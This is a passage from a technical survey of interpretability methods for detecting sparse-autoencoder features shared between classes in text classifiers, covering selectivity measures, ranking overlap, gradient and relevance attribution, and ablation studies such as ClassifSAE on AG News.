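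Morcos and colleagues note a related problem, that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index. They also repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose one feature fires on every Business article and nothing else, while another fires on every Business and Sci/Tech article and nothing else, always at the same strength. The first has a selectivity of 1 and the second 0.5. But the second is more informative about the class, providing a full bit compared with 0.81 bits for the first, because it splits the articles in half. Mutual information doesn't identify which classes share a feature either, so it can supplement the class scores but not replace them.

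High class-independence is also weak evidence that a feature represents something the classes have in common. On a set of bird photographs with 200 species, Norrenbrock and colleagues measured 97.0% for their own model, but 98.0% for an ordinary neural network not trained to be interpretable. PIP-Net, an earlier interpretable model that tends to learn a separate detector for each class, scored 75.6%. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) uses class-independence as a proxy for how general a feature is. The measure does seem to identify features devoted to one class, but a noisy feature that activates slightly on every input would score very high.

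*MonoQPM* (2026) describes another way for a feature to get a high class-independence score. A feature that serves several classes is meant to detect one simple thing they share, which is the efficient solution. It could instead learn to recognise each class separately and fire whenever any of them seems likely. The two kinds of feature have the same class-independence if they fire equally on the same classes.

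### High averages and weak detectors

A high average can also overstate how reliably a feature detects a class. Gale and colleagues compared several measures on the same units in AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes. In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a selectivity above 0.9. One unit in another layer looked like a detector of monarch butterflies. Its selectivity was 0.92, and butterflies made up 59 of the 60 images that activated it most. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 butterfly images, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all.

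Lowering the threshold includes more butterflies but also more of the other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest difference between the hit rate (the proportion of butterflies above it) and the false-positive rate (the proportion of other images above it). The difference was high, at 0.82, but about 99% of the images above the threshold were not butterflies, because butterflies were so rare that even a modest false-positive rate produced far more false positives than hits.

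This problem is much milder in a classifier with four equal classes. A hit rate of 91% and a false-positive rate of 9% also differ by 0.82, but on AG News only about 23% of the texts above the threshold would belong to other classes. Averages can still mislead, though. A mean activation of 0.9 on Business articles could come from a feature that fires at 0.9 on all of them or at 9 on only a tenth of them. The second feature may represent a narrow topic within Business, and if it is also active on a tenth of Sci/Tech articles, the classes share that topic rather than something typical of both.

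### Thresholds, frequent features and unequal classes

Suppose a feature fires on 200 Business articles at a strength of 3 and on 200 World articles at a strength of 0.2. Counting every activation above zero splits the feature evenly between the two classes. By total activation it is 94% Business, and with a threshold of 1 it is entirely Business. Small activations are often noise, so Le Bail and colleagues set a threshold above zero using Jenks natural breaks. This method divides a feature's activations into a low group and a high group so that the values within each group differ as little as possible. Only texts in the high group count as activating the feature.

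A low threshold is riskier when one active token is enough. With eight features active per token, an article of 50 tokens can activate up to 400 features, and longer articles tend to activate more. Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a fixed length, can add to the problem, because a feature that fires on padding will appear in articles of every class. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest leaving these tokens out.

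Very frequent features create overlap even without a threshold. If the ranking uses mean activation, a feature with a selectivity of only 0.03 and mean activations of 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 outranks the company-and-product feature for every class. Le Bail and colleagues found that some SAE features fired on a very large portion of their texts and were strongly correlated with each other. Their modified SAE penalises features that fire on more than a chosen share of texts, which they set at 10%.

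Normalised class scores correct for features that fire often, since the one above would score close to 1 for all four classes. But very rare features can score high by chance. A feature that fires on only three articles, all of them Business, gets the maximum score of 4. If a feature fires on three articles at random, there is a one in 16 chance that all three belong to the same class, so an SAE with thousands of features can easily produce many such cases. It makes sense to require a minimum number of activating texts before ranking features.

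Unequal class sizes can make a feature look less or more evenly shared than it is. The raw collection behind AG News had about twice as many World articles as Sci/Tech articles. A feature equally common in these two classes and absent from the others would have 66% of its activating texts in World. A feature that fires on 20% of World articles and 40% of Sci/Tech articles would look evenly shared, with about 16,300 activating texts in World and 16,500 in Sci/Tech. Class-independence has the same weakness because it adds up activations over all the texts in a class. Comparing class averages, or sampling the same number of texts from each class, solves the problem.

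### Comparing top-k lists

Once there is a ranking for each class, one can measure how much the top-$k$ lists have in common. The usual measure for two lists $A$ and $B$ is Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two top-20 lists with eight features in common contain 32 different features, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.25, even though 40% of each list is shared.

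Jaccard overlap does not take order into account. Rank-biased overlap does, by giving more weight to agreement near the top. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* explains that it also suits lists that have only some items in common, which many older measures of rank correlation cannot handle. In the form given in *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015), applied to lists of length $k$, it is

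$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the number of features that appear in the first $d$ places of both lists, divided by $d$. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez (2021), in *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT*, note that $p = 0.9$ gives about 86% of the weight to the first ten places, while $p = 0.99$ gives a similar weight to the first 100.

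Two lists of four features that share two features have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. If the shared features rank first and second in both lists, the agreements at depths 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and the rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.9$ is 0.28. If they rank third and fourth, it is 0.06. These values look low because the lists are short. Even identical lists of length $k$ score only $1 - p^k$ (*Don't Measure Once*, 2026), which is 0.34 here. *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* (2023) uses a version that adds $p^k A_k$, where $A_k$ is the agreement at depth $k$. This in effect assumes that the same agreement continues further down. Identical lists then score 1, and the two examples score 0.61 and 0.39.

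Ties are a problem for both measures. Every feature that fires only on Business articles has a normalised score of exactly 4, so if there are 50 of them, both the selection and the order of the top 20 are arbitrary. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) covers how to handle tied items within rank-biased overlap, but ties still need to be broken before the list is cut, for example by preferring features with more activating texts.

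The overlap expected by chance also depends on the length of the lists. Two random selections of $k$ features out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ features on average. For top-20 lists from 6,144 SAE features, that is 0.07 features, so even one shared feature is unlikely to be due to chance. For lists of 500, it is about 41. Haider and colleagues' two lists for film reviews each held 30% of the neurons and overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

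Frequent items can produce far more overlap than this. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez fine-tuned BERT to sort scientific papers into 22 fields and listed the words that received the most attention in each field. The comma ranked first in biology, in computer science, and in history and archaeology. They capped each field at 500 papers, so unequal class sizes were not the main reason. Commas are common in all kinds of writing, so their rank is not evidence that the three fields share a subject.

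Shuffling the class labels gives a better baseline than random selection. If the ranking uses mean activation, the most frequent features will top the list for every shuffled class, and the overlap may be close to 1. An overlap of 0.6 between the real Business and Sci/Tech lists would then mean that the two classes share fewer top features than two random groups of articles do.

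## Detecting shared features from attribution

A feature can be active on every Business article without affecting the Business score. Its direction may be at right angles to the class's row of weights, or later layers may not use it. Attribution methods therefore estimate how much each feature contributed to a chosen output.

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how far activation and influence differ in a language model that answers questions about short passages. They ranked SAE features by mean activation and again by estimated influence on the answer. Only 18% of the roughly 51 most active features were also among the 51 most influential. Setting the ten most active features to zero left 92% of the model's correct answers intact, whereas removing the ten most influential left only 51%.

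For different questions about the same passage, the top features overlapped by 90% when ranked by activation but by only 50% when ranked by influence. Similarly, an article's activations are the same for every class being considered, so only attribution can produce a separate ranking for each class.

### Gradient times activation

Let $y$ be any number that the classifier computes, such as the Business logit. A simple attribution score for feature $j$ is its activation times the gradient of $y$:

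$$A_j = z_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}$$

The gradient is the change in $y$ per unit of activation, so multiplying it by the activation estimates how much $y$ would fall if the feature were absent. When only the linear output layer follows the feature, the score for a logit is exactly the contribution $z_j\,(d_j \cdot w_c)$. With more layers in between, the score is an approximation that may hold only for small changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends shortlisting features with high scores and checking them by ablation.

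The approximation can be poor when the output levels off. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the input of a tanh unit, and the other inputs add up to zero. Removing the feature would lower the unit's output from 0.76 to 0. But the slope at an input of 1 is 0.42, so gradient times activation estimates a drop of only 0.42. *SAGE* (2024) discusses the worst case, in which the gradient is zero even though removing the feature would change the output.

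Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at $N$ points between zero and the actual activation:

$$\text{IG}_j = z_j \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \left. \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} \right|_{z_j \cdot i/N}$$

With ten points, the tanh example gives 0.79, close to the true 0.76, but this requires ten gradient calculations instead of one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used ten points for SAE features in a small language model in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They found that a single gradient was accurate for most features but gave values that were too low in the earliest layers. For an SAE close to a classifier's output, gradient times activation is probably good enough.

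Both methods give a score of zero to any inactive feature, including one that just missed the TopK cut. If an intervention earlier in the model weakens one of the selected features, a feature just below the cut can take its place, and a gradient computed with the selection fixed doesn't reflect this. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that such changes in selection account for most of the change in feature activations. Two classes could therefore share a backup feature that attribution doesn't detect.

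### Comparing a class with the rest

A feature that is about equally active on every article can still have large attribution scores for several classes. Karvonen and colleagues filter out such features by comparing activations on the class with activations elsewhere. They train a separate probe for each class, which distinguishes its texts from a mix of the others, and then calculate

$$I_{j,c} = (d_j \cdot P_c)\,(\bar z_{j,c} - \bar z_{j,\text{other}})$$

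Here $P_c$ is the probe's weight vector, $\bar z_{j,c}$ is the feature's mean activation on the class, and $\bar z_{j,\text{other}}$ is its mean activation on the other texts. The frequent feature that outranked the company-and-product feature for every class has mean activations of 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, so its mean on any class differs from its mean on the other texts by at most 0.13.

The company-and-product feature gets the following scores if the classifier's own rows of weights stand in for the probes:

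| | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature direction · class weights | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean activation on the class | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mean activation elsewhere | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Score | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

Sports gets a positive score even though the feature never fires on Sports articles, because both factors are negative. The feature counts against Sports and is less active there than elsewhere. Its absence does help to identify Sports articles, but saying that Sports shares the feature with Business would be misleading. Requiring both factors to be positive avoids this mistake.

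Sharing also lowers the score. A feature that fires at strength 1 on all Business articles and nothing else has a difference of 1. If it also fires on all Sci/Tech articles, the difference for each class is only 0.67, so class-specific features have an advantage in the ranking. The overlap also depends on how many features are selected. Karvonen and colleagues found no clear best number and needed more for larger models, so it makes sense to report overlap for several values of $k$.

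### The ranking depends on the target

Gradient methods need a target, the output $y$ whose change they explain. The usual choices are a class's logit and its probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relationship between them:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial z_j} - \sum_i p_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_j} \right)$$

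A feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. On a borderline article, the class's closest competitor dominates this average.

Suppose an article's logits without the company-and-product feature are −5 for World, −5 for Sports, 0 for Business and 0 for Sci/Tech. The last two classes each have a probability of about 0.50. The feature then adds 0, −1, 2.0 and 1.8 to the four logits. Its effect on Sci/Tech is positive or negative depending on the target:

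| Target | Effect for Business | Effect for Sci/Tech | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | +2.0 | +1.8 | How much does the feature add to the class's raw score? |
| Logit minus the mean of all four | +1.3 | +1.1 | Does the feature favour this class over the average class? |
| Probability | +0.05 | −0.05 | Does the feature make this class more likely for this article? |
| Logit minus the other class's logit | +0.2 | −0.2 | Does the feature favour this class over its rival? |

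The probability of Sci/Tech falls from about 0.50 to 0.45 here, but it rose to 0.41 when all four logits started equal. With probability as the target, the feature therefore looks shared on articles where World and Sports are still plausible, and specific to Business on the rest. A ranking averaged over many articles depends on the proportion of each kind.

When only two classes are plausible, no feature can raise both probabilities noticeably. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, saw this in heatmaps for an image classifier. Heatmaps explaining the logits looked much the same for the two most likely classes, while those explaining the probabilities were almost complementary. The probability-based maps were better at finding what separates the classes. In one test, they kept only the image regions that Grad-CAM, a common heatmap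 method, marked as supporting the second most likely class. That class's share of the two probabilities rose from 0.29 to 0.76 with probability-based maps, but only to 0.46 with logit-based maps.

Raw logits have the opposite weakness, because they include effects that are the same for every class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier altered so that activity in one corner of a late layer added the same amount to all logits. The probabilities did not change, but the logit-based heatmaps became strongly distorted. Even in an unaltered model, a logit-based map can highlight evidence for a rival class. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), the map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog in the same picture.

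The logit minus the mean is the best of these targets for finding shared features. It removes effects common to all classes, and in a classifier whose SAE features feed straight into the output layer, the sign of a feature's attribution does not depend on the other evidence in the article. Probability is better for explaining a particular prediction, and the difference between two logits is better for finding what separates a given pair of classes.

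Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, partly because the training loss depends on them. They note that gradients of probabilities can almost vanish when the classifier is nearly certain, which favours logits for methods that use a single gradient. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, but in most cases the results hardly differed. For a single text, the gradient of $\ln p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, so it ranks the features in the same order. Averaging over texts can change the order, because the logarithm gives more weight to texts on which the class had a low probability.

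### Signed and absolute scores

Many rankings use absolute values, so strong evidence against a class counts as much as strong evidence for it. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the Business logit, subtracts 2 from the Sci/Tech logit and leaves the other two unchanged. Its absolute score is 2 for both classes, so it ranks above the company-and-product feature, which scores 1.3 and 1.1 relative to the mean. A top-$k$ comparison would then count it as shared between Business and Sci/Tech, although it mainly separates them.

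The problem is worst with two classes. A feature's effects relative to the mean are then equal and opposite, so ranking features by absolute effect gives the same list for both classes.

Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, used unsigned word scores in their study of BERT models fine-tuned on sentiment. For one set of film reviews, the five highest-ranked words under one method included both "repetitive" and "hilarious". The ranking shows that both words matter, but not which rating each supports.

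Absolute scores are useful when the direction of an effect doesn't matter. Marks and colleagues use them to find everything that influences a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues use them to find features that carry an unwanted signal, such as a person's gender, but use signed scores to find features that support a particular class. To find shared features, one can list the features with the strongest positive and strongest negative scores separately for each class. The company-and-product feature would then be shared evidence for Business and Sci/Tech and, more weakly, against World and Sports.

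Signed scores can cancel when averaged. If later layers make a feature add 1 to a logit in half the articles and subtract 1 in the other half, its average score is zero, the same as a feature with no effect. Averaging the positive and negative scores separately avoids this.

### Concept relevance propagation

A class-specific score shows that two classes use a feature, but not whether they use it for the same thing. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed a method for image classifiers that helps with this. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with an output score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

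$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ added to unit $j$. If two inputs added 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5.

Concept relevance propagation adds conditions to this process. Starting from one class's score, the researcher lets relevance pass only through selected units at a chosen layer. The result shows how much those units contributed to that class and which parts of the input were responsible. Relevance maximisation then selects example inputs on which a unit was most relevant to the class, rather than most active.

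Achtibat and colleagues used this to study filter 361 in an image classifier. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the whole image. This one helped the model recognise safes, whistles, mops and several other objects by the faint white watermarks on many of their photographs. For pumas, it responded to whiskers, and for spider webs, to the threads. Someone looking only at the filter's strongest activations over all images could easily have missed some of these uses.

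Relevance also distinguished filters that looked similar from their activations. In one group that responded to buttons and keys, two filters for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts did the reverse. Ranking filters by activation could have listed all three as shared between the two classes.

If the company-and-product feature in the AG News classifier feeds straight into the output layer, its relevance to each class is its activation times a constant. Ranking articles by its relevance to Business or to Sci/Tech would then give the same list as ranking them by activation. Relevance maximisation adds information only for features in earlier layers, or if each list is restricted to articles of the class in question, and that restriction works just as well with activations.

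*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of relevance propagation for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks, which contain the neurons that many studies examine. *AttnLRP* (2024) introduced rules for attention layers and can score internal units as well as input tokens. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to its LXT software, shows how to calculate relevance at any layer by multiplying activations by gradients. However, *AttnLRP* labels neurons by their strongest activations, so it does not use the part of Achtibat and colleagues' method that reveals a neuron's different uses for different classes.

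*CRANE* (2026) comes closer to what is needed here. It starts relevance propagation from an output tied to a particular language and sums each neuron's relevance over all tokens, which gives every neuron a score per language. Replacing languages with news categories would give every neuron a score per category. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) scales relevance so that it sums to one, which makes scores comparable between layers. The method can also calculate what share of the relevance passing through one neuron also passes through another. In a text classifier, this could show whether two classes share an early feature but rely on different later ones, although the paper tests the method only on images.

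### Subtracting what classes share

Some methods deliberately remove shared evidence. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, do so for image classifiers. For each class, they find the classes that the model most often confuses with it and average the gradients of those classes' logits. They then remove the part of the class's own gradient $\gamma$ that points in the same direction as this average $\bar\gamma$:

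$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\gamma \cdot \bar\gamma}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2}\, \bar\gamma$$

In a hypothetical example with three AG News features, each unit of activation of the company-and-product feature raises the Business logit by 1.0 and the Sci/Tech logit by 0.9. The company earnings feature raises only the Business logit, by 1.0, and the processor speeds feature raises only the Sci/Tech logit, by 1.0. If Sci/Tech is the only confused class, CASE adjusts their effects for Business to 0.55, 1.0 and −0.50, respectively. The company-and-product feature drops from joint first to second, and the processor speeds feature now counts against Business. Simple subtraction would reduce the shared feature's score much more, to 0.1.

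Williamson and colleagues tested whether heatmaps for a model's two most likely classes highlighted different pixels. A method passed if the top 5% of pixels in the two heatmaps typically overlapped by less than half. CASE passed on all four ImageNet classifiers. Grad-CAM passed on only one, and it failed on that one too when the researchers used a different layer.

On one classifier, VGG, hiding the pixels that CASE selected lowered the model's confidence by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.15 for two methods that don't subtract shared evidence. Williamson and colleagues suggest that confidence can depend heavily on evidence that several classes share. The company-and-product feature, which mainly rules out World and Sports, is evidence of this kind.

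CASE pushes shared features down the ranking, so it is a poor choice for listing a class's most important features. Comparing scores before and after the subtraction could still help to find shared features, because a feature whose score drops sharply is likely to support the confused class too.

### One signed scale for all classes

White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, keeps shared features visible. His method, FLEX, explains classifiers that can give a text several labels at once. It does not look inside the classifier, but fits a simple linear model to the input features and the classifier's predictions:

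$$W = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} \Delta^{\top}$$

Each row of $\Delta$ holds the differences in mean feature values between examples that received a given label and those that did not. The matrix $S$ describes how features vary together within labels, and $\gamma I$ is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable (here $\gamma$ is a number, not a gradient). Because all labels use the same $S$, their weights are on a common scale. FLEX then lists the features that count towards each label and those that count against it, keeping only features whose means differ significantly. A feature can appear on the lists of several labels.

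To study internal features, one could replace the input features with SAE activations. For the company-and-product feature, the differences in means are −0.47 for World, −0.6 for Sports, 0.6 for Business and 0.47 for Sci/Tech. If the feature were uncorrelated with the others, its weights would have the same signs, and it would appear on the positive lists of Business and Sci/Tech and the negative lists of World and Sports. With four equally common, mutually exclusive classes, each feature's weights add up to zero, so no feature can be on all four positive lists, though one could be if texts can have several labels. With the 120,000 articles in AG News, even tiny differences are significant, so a minimum weight would be a better filter than the significance test.

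The main risk is that FLEX describes a classifier's predictions without establishing which features the classifier uses. White compared six kinds of classifier that mostly agreed on their predictions, but for one label in a collection of emails, a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier had none of their 20 most important words in common. If two features always fire together and the classifier uses only one of them, FLEX cannot identify which one and would list both as shared.

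## Testing by removal whether a feature serves several classes

Ablation removes a feature and measures the effect, which attribution only estimates. It needs no assumptions about how the later layers behave, but each text has to go through those layers again for every feature tested. This makes ablation better suited to a shortlist of features than to all 6,144 in an SAE.

### One feature, one row of numbers

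In the basic experiment, a researcher runs the classifier on a text and records the probability of every class. The researcher then sets one feature's activation to zero, rebuilds the hidden state without that feature, and runs the remaining layers again. The changes in probability form a row with one number per class.

Take the article that activates both the company-and-product feature, which adds 0, −1, 2.0 and 1.8 to the four logits, and the processor-speed feature, which adds 1 to the Sci/Tech logit. Removing the company-and-product feature has these effects:

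| | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before removal | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Probability after removal | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Change in probability | +0.14 | +0.16 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Change in logit | 0 | +1 | −2.0 | −1.8 |

Removing the feature lowers the probability of both Business and Sci/Tech, so the feature supported both classes in this article. But the classifier still predicts Sci/Tech, so a researcher who counts only changed predictions would conclude that the feature did nothing.

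Le Bail and colleagues use three summary measures: the change in accuracy, the label-flip rate (the share of texts whose predicted class changes) and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in class probabilities), which is 0.30 here. In their experiments, the three measures correlated strongly and ranked the methods in the same order. None of them shows which classes gained or lost probability, so a test for sharing has to keep the whole row of changes, one for each class.

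The result also depends on the value that replaces the feature's activation. Zero works well for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most texts. For a neuron whose average activation is 2 for every class, zero may be a value that the later layers never normally receive, so it is a poor choice. Replacing the activation with its overall mean removes only what varies between texts.

A removal test can also either keep or drop the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Subtracting the feature's contribution $z_j d_j$ from the original hidden state keeps the error. Le Bail and colleagues instead compare the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so the error is missing both times. If the error contains some of the evidence for Business, their method measures the feature's effect on a slightly different classifier. Keeping the error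 is safer for conclusions about the original classifier.

A row of zeros doesn't prove that the classifier ignores a feature. Suppose two features each add 5 to the Business logit and nothing to the others, and all four logits are otherwise equal. Business then has a probability of 99.99%. Removing either feature lowers it only to 98%, but removing both lowers it to 25%. Measuring the change in logits instead of probabilities solves this problem, because each removal lowers the Business logit by 5. If a later layer compensates for the missing feature, measuring logits doesn't help, and one has to remove features in groups.

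### Average effects and effects where the feature is active

Most features are inactive on most texts, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The average effect of removing a feature over all texts is therefore its average effect on the texts that activate it, multiplied by the share of texts that do. Le Bail and colleagues call the first average the global effect and the second the conditional effect. These correspond to the average treatment effect and the average treatment effect on the treated in statistics.

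The global flip rate, measured over all articles, and the flip rate on articles where a feature is active can rank features in opposite orders. If a hostage feature is active on 2% of articles and removing it changes the prediction for 30% of those, its global flip rate is 0.6%. A feature that is active on every article and whose removal changes 1% of predictions has a global flip rate of 1%, so it ranks higher on the global measure and lower on the other.

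The choice between global and conditional effects also affects whether a feature looks shared. Suppose a feature for gadget launches is active on 8% of Sci/Tech articles and 1% of Business articles, and removing it lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.2 wherever it is active. The global effect, which is the average drop over all articles in a class, is 0.016 for Sci/Tech but 0.002 for Business, so the feature looks specific to Sci/Tech. The conditional effect, which is the average drop over the articles that activate the feature, is 0.2 for both classes. The global effect measures how much each class depends on the feature overall, while the conditional effect measures what the feature does when it is active. The conditional effect is usually more informative about sharing, but it can be an average over very few texts, such as the 19 articles that make up 1% of the Business class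 in the AG News test set.

### Diagnosis codes in hospital notes

The probabilities of news categories must add up to one, so lowering some raises others. Hospital notes are different because one note can have many diagnoses. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied a classifier that assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases to such notes. It uses a 110-million-parameter medical version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a collection of anonymised hospital records, with 38,427 used for training and 8,750 for evaluation.

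This classifier uses label attention, which gives each token a separate weight for each code. Sometimes it puts a high weight on a word with no medical content, such as "and" for the postoperative wound infection code. Wu and colleagues trained SAEs on the token vectors and found that the vector for this "and" contained a feature for wounds that fail to heal. Attention had evidently moved information from the surrounding words into that vector.

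To find out which codes each feature supports, they removed one active feature at a time from a token's vector:

$$\tilde h = h - z_j d_j$$

They then recalculated the probability of every code and listed the codes with the largest drops for each feature. A feature can have several codes on its list, so this method finds features shared between classes without extra work.

The lists seem informative. Wu and colleagues took stop words (common words such as "and") that label attention had marked as highly relevant to a code, and looked up the strongest features in each word's vector. The code was among the top ten for these features in 91% of cases, compared with 53% for principal components and 37% for a random encoder.

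A second experiment measured how precisely an ablation affects one code. Wu and colleagues removed features from the highlighted tokens and divided the drop in the most probable code by the total absolute change in all other codes:

| Removed from the highlighted tokens | Drop in the top code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, standard sparsity penalty | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
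| SAE features, SPINE (an alternative training loss) | 0.862 | 2.703 | 0.319 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| The whole token | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Individual coordinates | 0.575 | 2.105 | 0.273 |
| Random directions | 0.845 | 387.9 | 0.002 |

Total changes above 2 would be impossible if the probabilities of all codes added up to one, so each code presumably has its own yes-or-no probability.

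Wu and colleagues' method has the highest ratio, from which they conclude that it has the most precise effect on predictions, but the ratio is only 3% higher than for deleting the whole token. Even in the best case, the other codes together change three times as much as the top code. Most of the precision seems to come from choosing the right tokens. When they removed features from every token instead of only the highlighted ones, the ratio fell to 0.005 for the standard SAE and 0.061 for SPINE.

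A low ratio isn't necessarily bad, either. A feature for poor wound healing should affect several wound-related codes, but these changes lower the ratio just as a change in the code for depression would. The full list of affected codes would distinguish these cases.

Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave the classifier a text of only padding tokens, set one feature at a time to a very high activation of 50, and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. With SPINE, 1,353 features caused such a rise in 3,681 codes, nearly all the codes in the set, so each of these features must have raised at least 2.7 codes on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that the features represent broader concepts than individual codes.

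That is plausible, but the count alone is weak evidence for it because 768 random directions raised just as many codes. At such a high activation, almost any direction may affect several classes. The codes raised by SPINE features matched the highlighted stop words 89% of the time, compared with 26% for random directions, which is better evidence.

### ClassifSAE

Le Bail and colleagues ran the largest set of ablations on news classifiers. Their modified SAE, ClassifSAE, has a training loss with three parts:

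$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first part of the training loss is the usual reconstruction loss, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating. The second part trains a linear classifier together with the SAE to reproduce the original model's predictions from only a subset of the features, which pushes the features relevant to the task into that subset. The third part penalizes features that activate too often. With batches of 500 texts and a limit of 10%, each feature can activate without penalty on the 50 texts where it is strongest, and any activation on the other 450 adds to the loss.

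Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE on seven models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The datasets were AG News, IMDB film reviews and two collections of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for sentiment. Five of the models were fine-tuned. For Mistral and Llama, they instead trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the text and left the models' weights unchanged.

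Every method in the comparison had to produce 20 features, which Le Bail and colleagues call concepts. The alternatives were an ordinary TopK SAE; independent component analysis (ICA), a standard statistical technique; ConceptSHAP, which is designed to find concepts that preserve the model's predictions; and HI-Concept, which also trains its concepts so that removing them changes the predictions.

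They measured coherence of meaning with a new score, ConceptSim. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns every text that activates a concept into a vector $e(s)$, and ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these texts:

$$\text{ConceptSim}(j) = \frac{1}{\binom{N_j}{2}} \sum_{s \neq s'} \frac{e(s) \cdot e(s')}{\lVert e(s) \rVert\, \lVert e(s') \rVert}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of texts that activate concept $j$, and the sum counts each pair once. A concept that activates only on articles about hostages should score higher than one that also activates on articles about oil prices. When averaging the scores, Le Bail and colleagues give more weight to concepts with more pairs, so that a concept active on three nearly identical articles doesn't inflate the result.

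For BERT on AG News, the results were as follows:

| | Predictions changed by removing an active concept | ConceptSim | Texts that activate the average concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 53.0% | 0.111 | 33.5% |
| ClassifSAE | 14.3% | 0.157 | 9.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 11.4% | 0.123 | 26.3% |
| TopK SAE | 0.9% | 0.130 | 24.2% |
| ICA | 0.6% | 0.063 | 100% |

Averaged over all four datasets, removing an active concept from BERT changed 9.9% of predictions with ClassifSAE and 29.7% with HI-Concept. HI-Concept's higher rate is unsurprising because its training loss rewards roughly what this test measures. Its flip rate also varied widely across the seven models on AG News, from 7% to 81%. ClassifSAE's ranged from 14% to 24% and was higher than HI-Concept's for three of the models. ClassifSAE had the highest ConceptSim of all five methods for every model on AG News.

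Le Bail and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between causal influence and interpretability. It matters for studying shared features because a concept that changes half of all predictions is of limited use if no one can say what it represents. But a limit of 10% is well below the 25% of articles in each AG News class, so ClassifSAE is biased towards narrow topics. A concept as broad as "a company and its technology product" might exceed the limit. ConceptSim may also favour narrow topics, since articles from two classes are usually less alike than articles from one.

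The flip rates measure how much a concept matters, but not which classes it matters to. One of Le Bail and colleagues' examples suggests what a full row could add. A fine-tuned Pythia model classified an article about Lithuania's basketball team beating the United States as World instead of Sports. Three concepts were active, two associated with Sports and one with World. Integrated gradients traced the World concept mainly to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency whose stories are often about world events. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this concept caused the mistake. Removing it would be a simple check, because the prediction should then change to Sports.

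They also removed concepts in groups, one class at a time, with each concept assigned to the class for which it has the highest normalised class score. They removed the most active 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of a class's concepts, measured the loss of accuracy over all articles, and averaged the result over the four classes. They did this for most of the methods, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters trained on AG News.

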